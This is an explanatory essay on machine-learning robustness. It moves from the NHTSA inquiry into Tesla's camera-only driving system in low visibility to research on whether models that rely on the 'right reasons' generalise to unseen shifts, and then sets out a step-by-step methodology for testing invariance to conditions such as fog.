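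By July 2026, the visibility investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the American site Electrek. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras in each crash. The investigation had become an *engineering analysis*, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

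On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for missing the deadline. One request concerned an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", along with related messages, test records and data. Tesla had announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two models and relying on cameras. NHTSA also asked about 15 marketing claims, including one that the system could drive in a blizzard.

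The investigation still appears to be open. The most recent account, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), describes it as ongoing on 5 December 2026, but the article is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence.

All nine crashes happened in poor visibility because NHTSA was investigating crashes in those conditions, so they don't prove that poor visibility defeats the system. To find out whether fog raises the risk, one would need to know how far these cars drove in fog with the system switched on, and how often they crashed over the same distance in clear weather. The increase from four crashes to nine is also hard to interpret, because the number of cars grew by a third and investigators had more time to find cases.

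Even a crash that fog clearly contributed to could have several causes. The camera may not have captured the obstacle. The network may have failed to recognise a visible obstacle, either because fog had weakened the right features or because the network relied on other ones. Or the system may have detected the obstacle but driven too fast to stop. The driver also failed to intervene, perhaps partly because of the warnings. NHTSA is examining Tesla's 2024 change to the alert for impaired performance, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its sound.

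"Radar Saves Us" could help narrow this down. If it contains tests in which radar detected obstacles that the cameras missed, this would suggest that the missing information mattered more than how the network used the information it had. NHTSA reportedly thinks the document may reflect what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras, but that would not be evidence of what caused any particular crash.

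Recordings from the cars would be more useful. If an attentive person can spot the obstacle in the camera footage in time to stop, the footage contained the information and the system failed to use it. If nobody can spot it, even a network that relied on the right features would probably have missed it.

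## Can the reasons be measured directly, and do they predict robustness?

Researchers can measure some of what a model relies on, but no measure tried so far reliably predicts how well the model will do under a shift. Footage that shows a visible obstacle before a crash doesn't show what information the network used. Researchers have tried to find out in three ways: mapping the pixels that influence an answer, testing whether a network prefers the same cues as people, and searching for pictures that a network treats as equivalent.

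### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) turned the idea of right reasons into a term that developers can add to the training loss. One of its examples is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had given these patients better care.

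The method uses the *input gradient*, which is the rate at which a model's output changes as each pixel changes. An expert marks the pixels that should not matter, so that A_nd is 1 if pixel d of picture n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Let y_nk be 1 if k is the correct class for picture n and 0 otherwise, and let p_nk be the probability that the model gives to class k. The loss is

−Σ y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ².

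The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity to the marked pixels, and the third is ordinary weight decay on the weights θ. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging them on relevant ones, because even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the picture is far from the boundary between two classes.

The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, while the same architecture scored 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%.

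Ross and colleagues also had a version for cases where nobody knows the right reasons. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains another network with a penalty on the gradients at those pixels. On the digits with squares, the second network already matched the accuracy on normal digits. Repeating the procedure gives several accurate models with different reasons, but an expert still has to choose among them.

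### Better accuracy without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a possible red herring when diagnosing poor generalization*, expected such penalties to improve accuracy under a shift by making networks use the right part of the picture. They compared ordinary training with five methods that use an expert's outline of the relevant region:

- *Masked* trains on pictures in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled.
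- *ActDiff* penalises the distance between the network's representations of a picture and of its shuffled version.
- *Adversarial* trains a second network to tell those two representations apart, while the first network learns to make them indistinguishable.
- *GradMask* penalises gradients outside the region, using the difference between the scores for the two classes.
- *RRR* is Ross and colleagues' penalty.

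The first task was to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. Each picture also had a box in a bottom corner, on the left for one cross and on the right for two. The test reversed the corners, so a network that used the box would always be wrong. The researchers measured networks by *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a random picture from the positive class a higher score than a random one from the other class. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always ranking the two pictures the wrong way round gives 0.

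Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0. The other five methods all reduced reliance on the box, but GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never performed as well as possible. Networks whose maps highlighted the crosses tended to generalise better. The exception was the Masked networks, which generalised well even though their maps still highlighted the box.

The other two tasks used real chest X-rays. In one, networks had to detect an enlarged heart. During training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection of X-rays and 90% of the healthy ones from another, and the test reversed this. The expert's region was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where earlier networks had used the patient's shoulders. In the other, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Doctors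 had marked the affected areas with boxes.

Viviano and colleagues scored each map by selecting its most influential pixels, as many as the expert's region contained, and measuring their overlap with that region. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 is a perfect match. The scores are averages over ten training runs, with maps made from input gradients.

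| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. On enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both scores, but the Masked networks had the highest AUC and a lower overlap than ordinary training. Across the six methods, the correlation between AUC and overlap is 0.40 for hearts and −0.21 for pneumonia. Correlations from only six methods are weak evidence, but Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship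 across the individual training runs.

RRR didn't beat ordinary training by any meaningful margin on either task. One possible reason is that a network can reduce RRR's penalty by becoming less confident instead of ignoring the marked pixels. With two classes and a predicted probability p, the penalised gradient equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so it is zero when p is ½. GradMask's penalty doesn't have this factor. Nobody tested this explanation in these experiments.

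The other methods' gains also came with worse performance when the misleading link was absent from both training and test data. In that setting, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia, while ActDiff reached 0.63 and 0.60. The researchers also tuned every method on validation pictures with the same reversed link as the test pictures. A developer facing an unseen shift wouldn't have such pictures.

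### What a map can miss

The maps may be poor measurements of a network's reasons, so these results don't prove that those reasons are irrelevant to its robustness. Viviano and colleagues made maps in two other ways. *Integrated gradients* add up the gradients as a black picture gradually turns into the real one, and *occlusion* blanks out one small square at a time and records how much the output changes. For pneumonia, the Masked networks had better overlap than ordinary ones with integrated gradients (0.08 against 0.05) but worse overlap with occlusion (0.04 against 0.08).

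Even a perfect map would show only where the evidence is. The two X-ray collections may differ in contrast or processing inside the lungs as well as at the edges, and a network that relied on the difference inside the lungs would still get an excellent map. A car detector's map could also cover the car exactly whether the network used the car's outline, the texture of its paint or the sharpness of its edges, which fog affects to different degrees. Viviano and colleagues note that none of their methods removes misleading cues inside the expert's region, and that their samples were small and their shifts large.

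Some recent models avoid part of the problem by making the explanation a step in the prediction. The model in Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, divides a picture into regions. Region i gets a score gᵢ for each class and a weight αᵢ, and the total for the class is

Σ αᵢ gᵢ.

The map is exact because each term is that region's actual contribution. On Waterbirds, this model's worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best of the other models that base their predictions on named concepts. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that methods without such explanations can do better. The map also doesn't show how each region's score is computed. An ordinary network still does that, and it may use the wrong features.

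### Shape, texture and fog

If a map can't distinguish an outline from a texture, a tester can use images in which the two belong to different objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

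The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% and was more robust than the original to nearly every distortion they tried, but not to blur. Another ResNet-50, trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures, reduced the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, with gains on fog, frost and snow. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a shape-based representation makes a network more robust, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave shape relatively stable.

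This was perhaps the best-known experimental argument that right reasons bring robustness. But repainting the training pictures had made them much more varied as well as making texture useless.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They used edge maps, which resemble line drawings and keep an object's shape but not its texture. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, and every network also trained on ordinary photographs at some stage. All of them scored about 87% on clean pictures. The middle columns show answer counts for 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

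| Main training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on ImageNet-C's corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

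Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the one trained on photographs alone. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape answers and accuracy is −0.04. All four networks trained on repainted pictures were more robust than the two that weren't, so the variety of styles explains the robustness much better than shape bias does. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings.

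The edge-map network resembles the sign reader imagined at the start, which read the right digits but relied on sharp edges that fog would soften. Preferring shape doesn't help if the network can detect shape only from crisp lines. The shape-biased network in Geirhos and colleagues' study also did worse than the ordinary one on blurred pictures, and they suspected this was because it relied on sharp edges.

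A further experiment suggests that the ordinary network had learned useful features without relying on them much. Mummadi and colleagues froze its filters and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift their outputs, using blurred pictures. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. They infer that the robust features were already there but had too little weight. This complicates the question of whether a network has "learned" the right features, but it doesn't solve the problem of shifts not seen in training, since the retraining used the same kind of blur as the test.

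Researchers disagree about how to measure shape bias. Testing a network on pictures with conflicting cues shows which cue it follows, but not how much it needs each one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour instead of setting them against each other. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Colour or texture may well be the right reason in those fields, so a high shape bias wouldn't be a sign of good reasons in every field.

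### Forty-eight versions of one network

Mummadi and colleagues tested one human-like preference against one kind of robustness, while Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested three such preferences against four kinds of generalisation. Their 48 main networks were all ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Some correlations from earlier studies disappeared once the architecture was fixed.

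The first preference was shape bias. The second was a preference for coarse or fine detail, which they measured by filtering out one or the other and seeing how much accuracy remained. The third was the *critical band*, the range of detail sizes at which added noise does the most harm. This band is narrower for people than for networks. The tests covered ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult ones, sketches and other artistic versions, and adversarial attacks.

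None of the three predicted generalisation across the board:

- Networks with a stronger shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs. If we leave out networks with adversarial training, shape bias went with better accuracy only on sketches and other artistic versions, and only moderately.
- A preference for coarse detail, which people share, had no meaningful correlation with anything except resistance to attacks.
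- Some ability to use fine detail, which people can barely recognise on its own, went with better results on everything except attacks.
- A narrower critical band also tended to go with better results except against attacks, but with many exceptions.

The result on fine detail is a problem for the view that right reasons are human reasons. Shortcuts that occur in both the training and test pictures might explain it, though Gavrikov and Keuper think it unlikely that such different test sets all share them. Even the network best at using fine detail alone recognised only 9% of pictures that way. Gavrikov and Keuper also warn that their adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another, and that a preference that predicts little by itself might still help in combination with others.

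### Pictures that a network can't tell apart

Unlike the measures so far, *model metamers* don't require anyone to guess what the network might be using. A model metamer is an input that a network represents in the same way as some natural picture, however different the two look to people. The name comes from colour vision, where two physically different mixtures of light can look identical.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows. They recorded the network's internal numbers h(x) for a natural picture x at some stage of processing. They then started from random noise x′ and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

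‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖.

They kept a result only if the match was far closer than chance and the network put both pictures in the same class. Each stage computes its numbers from the stage before, so two pictures that match at one stage also match at every later stage.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised those from early stages, but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages of ten standard vision networks. Many of these late-stage pictures looked like noise, although the network still classified them the same way as the original. Speech recognition networks and networks trained without labels had the same problem.

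Metamers reveal a failure that a fog test can't. A fog test checks whether the network still answers "car" when fog is added to a picture but the car remains visible. With a metamer, the network still answers "car" although nobody can see one. The network is invariant to a change that alters what a person would call the correct answer, so the change isn't a nuisance.

Training on repainted pictures didn't make the metamers more recognisable, so texture bias is not the cause. Adversarial training made them considerably more recognisable, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, metamers from late stages were far from fully recognisable.

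Networks with more recognisable metamers were not consistently more robust to attacks. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between recognisability and robustness was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with adversarial training and those without. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust to attacks, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than the robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

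### Invariances that two networks share

Other networks also often failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. This suggests that many of these invariances are quirks of a single network, and not something the task requires. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a score for how far two networks share them. It takes a set of pictures X and finds a second set X′ that network m₁ represents in almost the same way. It then asks whether network m₂ also represents the two sets alike:

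STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average of S(m₂(X), m₂(X′)), over several choices of X′.

S is CKA, a standard measure of similarity between sets of representations, for which 1 means a perfect match. The score depends on the direction of comparison. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input shares all the invariances of any other network, but the reverse isn't true.

Nanda and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks' representations of ordinary pictures seemed almost identical, with a CKA of 0.97, but they shared far fewer invariances, with STIR scores of 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. On pictures that the first network treated as equivalent to the originals, the two networks gave the same answer only 52% of the time. On pictures that the second network treated as equivalent, they agreed only 35% of the time. Underspecification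 therefore affects invariances too, and comparing networks on ordinary pictures can hide it.

Adversarial training raised the STIR scores of such a pair to 0.93 and 0.94. But when Nanda and colleagues compared networks trained with three adversarial methods, which gave similar accuracy and robustness, the scores were mostly only around 0.5. Networks can therefore do similarly well on a robustness test while having different invariances. A high score also doesn't show that the shared invariances are good ones, since two networks could share the same mistake.

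### Traces of the camera

Networks rely partly on information that people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into representations for other systems to use. A simple classifier could tell from these representations how software had compressed or resized a picture. It could often also tell the make of the camera, which is as clearly a nuisance factor as fog is.

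The researchers traced this to the training data. In captioned pictures from the web, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so signs of the lens help predict the caption. To test the explanation, they gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG compression setting and varied how often pictures in the class used it. The stronger the link between class and setting, the more the network's representation revealed about compression, and also about resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Accuracy on the original test pictures fell when the link was strong.

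A representation can contain information that never affects an answer, so Stojnić and colleagues also measured whether information about compression interfered with classification. They classified each picture by the stored pictures with the most similar representations. In one version, the stored pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture and the rest had a different one. The other version reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both, but many encoders were not. They also found interference in a similar test with different kinds of camera.

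Reducing this sensitivity often improved robustness. The researchers added a layer to existing encoders and trained it to hide the compression settings, which also hid some of the other traces. Accuracy often rose on ImageNet-C and on sets of sketches and artistic renditions, especially for the encoders that were most sensitive beforehand. It sometimes fell for DINOv2, which was among the least sensitive. In a separate experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 with added blur, colour changes and greyscale pictures. Its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

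This measurement gives the best support here for the idea that better reasons bring robustness, although some of the gain on ImageNet-C may come from training on similar effects, since ImageNet-C includes both blur and JPEG compression. That explanation is less likely for the gains on sketches and renditions. The added layer is also a case of robustness by exclusion extending to nuisances its training had not targeted, as Jaiswal and colleagues had hoped.

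An explanation map would probably miss this kind of shortcut, because compression and camera settings leave traces all over the picture, including on the car. Detectors trained on clear American roads did worse in European weather, and these traces could account for part of the drop, because the cameras changed too.

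## How can invariance to an unseen shift be tested?

To test a model's invariance to fog, a tester can keep fog out of the training data, add it to test pictures without changing anything else, and vary it together with any cue that the model might use as a shortcut. Even a perfect result shows invariance only to the shifts that somebody thought to test. The full procedure has eight steps.

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
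| --- | --- |
| 1. Name the shift and the quantity that should stay constant | Choosing the tolerance after seeing the results |
| 2. Withhold whole families of perturbation from training | Mistaking practice on a milder version for generalisation |
| 3. Search the training data for the shift | Calling a familiar condition unseen |
| 4. Compare matched pairs of inputs | Blaming the weather for a change of road or camera |
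| 5. Vary the nuisance and the suspected shortcut together | Passing a model that relies on the background |
| 6. Search for the worst case as well as measuring the average | Missing rare failures |
| 7. Repeat the test on real data | Trusting a simulation that leaves out what makes real fog difficult |
| 8. Compare confidence with accuracy | Accepting a model that is as sure in thick fog as in clear air |

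### What should stay the same

Several of these steps draw on *metamorphic testing*, which software engineers introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know in advance. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but can still check that a program's answers for 1.3 and −1.3 differ only in sign. A *metamorphic relation* has the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If two inputs are related by R_in, their outputs must be related by R_out. For a driving system, R_in might be "x₂ is x₁ with rain added", and R_out might be "the two steering angles are about the same".

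"About" needs a number. *DeepTest* (2017), which applied the method to networks that steer a car from camera pictures, describes the trade-off. A car can safely take slightly different angles, so demanding identical ones produces false alarms, while a loose tolerance lets real faults through. Its rule accepts the angle θ_t for an altered picture if

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ is the labelled angle, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and the tester chooses λ. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) gives the same warning for cars that share their sensor data, because the positions of detected objects drift slightly even when nothing is wrong.

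Whether a network passes an invariance test can depend on the tolerance, which is how much its output may change before the change counts as a failure. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to turn sunny road pictures into snowy and rainy ones. They then counted the pictures for which a steering network's angle changed by more than the tolerance.

| Steering network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
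| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman fails 656 times with a tolerance of 10° and never with 40°. According to *DeepTest*, the car used to take these pictures could steer at most 25° either way. If both papers measure the angle in the same way, a network that steers 20° left in sunshine and 20° right in rain would pass with a tolerance of 40°. The tester should therefore set the tolerance before the test, based on what the car can safely do.

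Some shifts change the correct answer as well as the input. Fog, for example, changes the correct speed for a car. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested networks that count people in photographs under 23 corruptions. Seven of these, such as cropping the picture or placing objects in the foreground, can remove people from view. If a crop removes 13% of a crowd of 400, the correct count becomes 348, and a network that gave this count would be scored as wrong by 52 if the label stayed at 400. Hasan and Peng updated the labels to avoid this.

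### Keeping the shift unseen

Withholding only the severe levels of a perturbation from training is a weaker test than withholding every level. In Li and colleagues' simulated tests, all five detectors, including L4DR, scored 6 to 16 points lower for map position in medium and heavy snow when light snow was left out of training. A test that withheld only medium and heavy snow would not have revealed this weakness.

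Names are a poor guide to which corruptions belong in the same family. Defocus, camera movement and smoothing by the camera's software all look like blur, but Becker and colleagues point out that they arise differently, and that a detector that works on artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on defocus or motion blur. Two programs' versions of "Gaussian blur" can also differ in their effects and severity levels. To test on unseen blur, a tester should therefore withhold everything that looks like blur. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure could help find less obvious members of the family, such as stacks of slightly shifted copies of an image.

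The withheld family also has to stay out of tuning. Li and colleagues' method can skip its weather correction when a scene looks normal, and they set the threshold for skipping it using only the kinds of weather in the training data. If they had tuned the threshold on the withheld fog, fog would no longer have been an unseen shift.

A company will usually want to train its final model on all the weather data it has, including the fog it withheld for the test. The test is then evidence about the training method, and only indirectly about the final model. Repeating the test with a different family withheld each time gives a better idea of how well the method works in new conditions.

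Withholding fog from the last stage of training also does little to make it an unseen condition if the model saw fog during pretraining. The tester would have to search the pretraining data for fog by caption and by visual similarity, since many captions won't mention the weather. If the developer doesn't release those data, the tester can use an invented distortion that is unlikely to be in them, as LAION-C does. Otherwise, the tester can claim only that the model works in fog, not that it copes with unseen conditions. That may be enough for someone who just wants a safe car.

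### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two inputs that differ only in the nuisance. Without matched pairs, it is easy to confuse the effect of weather with the effects of other changes, as when detectors trained on American roads were tested in fog on European ones.

Pairs also show whether a model gets the same pictures right in fog as in clear air, which average accuracy can't.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this kind of testing to language models. Their method, CheckList, includes:

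- *invariance tests*, which change something irrelevant, such as the place name in a tweet about an airline, and expect the same answer;
- *directional tests*, which change something relevant and expect the answer to move in a known direction, so that adding "You are lame." must not make a tweet count as more positive;
- *minimum functionality tests*, which are simple examples with known answers.

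One study changed the place names in texts that commercial models judged as positive or negative. The judgement changed in 7% of tests for Microsoft's model, 21% for Google's and 15% for Amazon's.

A model that called every tweet neutral would pass all the invariance tests, so CheckList also needs its tests with known answers. In one of these tests, which used sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the Microsoft and Amazon models failed every time and Google's failed 90% of the time.

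Those models date from 2019, but more capable ones can also be consistently wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of the tests on average. The researchers also had correct answers for the original inputs, so they could check what a pass was worth. (The shares are approximate and add up to 101% because of rounding.)

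| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

When the relation held, the original answer was still wrong about a third of the time. The automatic comparison handled questions with several right answers poorly, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded differently. Still, a model that misunderstands a sentence will often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way.

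Some violations are false alarms. Cho and colleagues inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, one edit was meant to add a small misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul".

Testers can now edit pictures with plain-language instructions, but the results can also contain errors. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that changes driving scenes with instructions like "make it rainy". *RePair* (2026), which used automatic editing to make closely matched pictures and captions, reports problems with 60 of 800 results. In 21 cases, the image editor rebuilt the whole scene instead of making the one intended change.

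*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for image edits. Software marks the region that an edit should affect, and the edit passes if the image changes enough inside that region and very little outside it. This works when the edit adds or removes an object. Fog changes the whole picture, so the tester needs another check, such as asking people whether they still see the same cars in the same places.

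Testing a network that works with video poses a further problem, because a simulated shift may be inconsistent between frames. In the rain test, Autumn's count is the same at every tolerance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is unstable because it has no memory of earlier frames. But Autumn first calculates how the scene moves between frames, and the researchers made each rainy frame separately. If the artificial rain changed abruptly from one frame to the next, the test may have measured a flaw in the simulation. *AutoMT* avoids frame-by-frame editing by using a video generator.

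The tester may also expect the wrong relation between the outputs for a well-made pair of inputs. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, added snow that partly hid the road but still required a steering network's output to stay about the same. They used violations of this requirement to predict crashes in a driving simulator. The snow test predicted 141 of 196 crashes, but it also raised 72 false alarms, a third of all its warnings. Crashes made up 29% of the test cases, far more than on real roads. If they made up 1%, about 95% of the warnings would be false at the same error rates.

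### Crossing the weather with the shortcut

Matched pairs that differ only in weather can't reveal reliance on the background, because the background is the same in both pictures. A *crossed design* tests every combination of weather and background. The following invented accuracies are for a company that accepts a loss of up to 10 points under any shift. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the company's ordinary test pictures.

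| | Clear air | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background agrees with the label | 98% | 97% |
| Background misleads | 90% | 40% |
| Company's ordinary test set | 97.6% | 94.2% |

Fog lowers the detector's accuracy on the ordinary test set by less than four points, so the detector passes the weather test. It also passes a separate background test in clear air, where a misleading background lowers accuracy by eight points. But when fog and a misleading background are combined, the detector is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

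A misleading background lowers performance by 8 points in clear air and by 57 in fog. The difference of 49 points is the *interaction* between weather and background, and the company can't measure it by changing one factor at a time.

The earlier fog calculation produces the same pattern. With the background cue added, the best rule is right in 92.6% of scenes with a misleading background when the air is clear, but in only 4.5% when it is foggy.

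The design works best with the same number of pictures in every cell, half of them with cars. Among 1,000 ordinary foggy pictures, only about 50 would have a misleading background, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. With 400 foggy pictures that have a misleading background, the margin is about five points.

Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations to test. Five kinds of weather, four backgrounds and three times of day make 60, so a tester may have to cross only the most worrying pairs of factors. The tester also has to suspect a shortcut before testing for it. Explanation maps can suggest shortcuts to test, though they may miss cues that lie on the car itself.

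### Worst cases and real weather

Random testing easily misses rare failures. If a model fails at 1% of the combinations of fog density, lighting and camera angle, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of finding no failure. A search can do better by using the results so far to choose the next tests.

*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) reports such a comparison for models that interpret images for underwater robots. An evolutionary algorithm searched for small sets of changes that would make the models' predictions fail, and exposed more failures than random search.

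The search needs limits, because otherwise it may find fog so thick that nobody could see the car. It also doesn't show how common failures are, so the tester should report the average over randomly chosen conditions as well as the worst case.

Real data are essential for testing in fog, because simulated fog has been a poor predictor of results in real fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) gives the example of DA-Detect, a method for adapting detectors to new weather. DA-Detect had raised average precision from 23.4% to 42.3% on street scenes with simulated fog. On real fog images from DAWN, a collection of traffic pictures, it scored 20.4%, while the comparison detector scored 21.4%.

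Real pictures rarely come in pairs that differ only in the fog, but a tester can get close. A fixed camera at a junction records the same street in clear air and in fog, with only the traffic changing besides the weather. On a test track, the tester could leave the same parked cars and dummies in place until fog arrives.

### Does confidence fall with the evidence?

In the earlier fog calculation, a model that stayed as confident in fog as in clear air would be overconfident by almost 29 points. To check for this, the tester can group answers by fog density and confidence. Answers with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time at every density.

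The error can also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each detection from an object detector was a real object. On new images from the dataset it was trained on, its average error was 0.11 percentage points. But in DAWN's images of real fog, among detections with an estimated probability of about 9%, 17% were real. These estimates were too low, so a system that relied on them would discard more real objects than intended.

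### How much a pass proves

Suppose that a model passes tests on n types of shift and fails none. If a share p of all types would make it fail, and the tester drew the n types independently at random, the chance of passing every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 15 shifts, the bound is 18%, so a model that passes all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C could still fail on nearly a fifth of all shifts. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 passes, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

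These figures are too optimistic because related corruptions aren't independent draws. A model that handles Gaussian noise will probably handle shot noise too, so passing the second test adds little evidence. The table shows how the bound changes if each family of corruptions counts as a single draw.

| Collection | Types | Bound | Families | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 18% | 4 | 53% |
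| CrowdCC | 23 | 12% | 6 | 39% |
| Becker and colleagues' image faults | 59 | 5% | 12 | 22% |

If the draws were otherwise random, the correct figure would usually lie between the two bounds. A model that passes a test on one kind of blur is more likely, but not certain, to pass a test on another.

The shifts used in real tests aren't random draws, however, and no calculation can correct for that. Nobody has a complete list of shifts to draw from. Researchers tend to choose corruptions that are easy to program, and developers fix the failures they find, then retest on the same list. The bound also gives every type of shift equal weight, though some are far more common or dangerous than others.

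A tester can get closer to random sampling by choosing a definite population, such as all the days on which a fleet will drive in certain cities next year. If the cars pass on 59 randomly chosen days, the tester can be 95% confident that they would fail on fewer than 5% of those days. (This assumes that one day's test reliably shows whether the cars would fail.) But if dense fog occurs on one day in 200, there is a 74% chance that none of the 59 days will have any.

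### Guarantees and their assumptions

Some methods come with a formal guarantee. A detector gives each possible object a score, and a threshold determines which objects it reports. Lowering the threshold in fog finds more cars but causes more false alarms. *Conformal risk control* uses labelled pictures to set the threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a chosen limit.

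Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of weather. Given n labelled pictures of one kind, let M(t) be the average share of objects that the detector misses at threshold t. They choose the highest t for which

n/(n + 1) · M(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the budget. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the detector misses every object in the next picture. If the budget is 20%, M(t) can be at most 19.4% with 128 pictures, but only 11.1% with nine.

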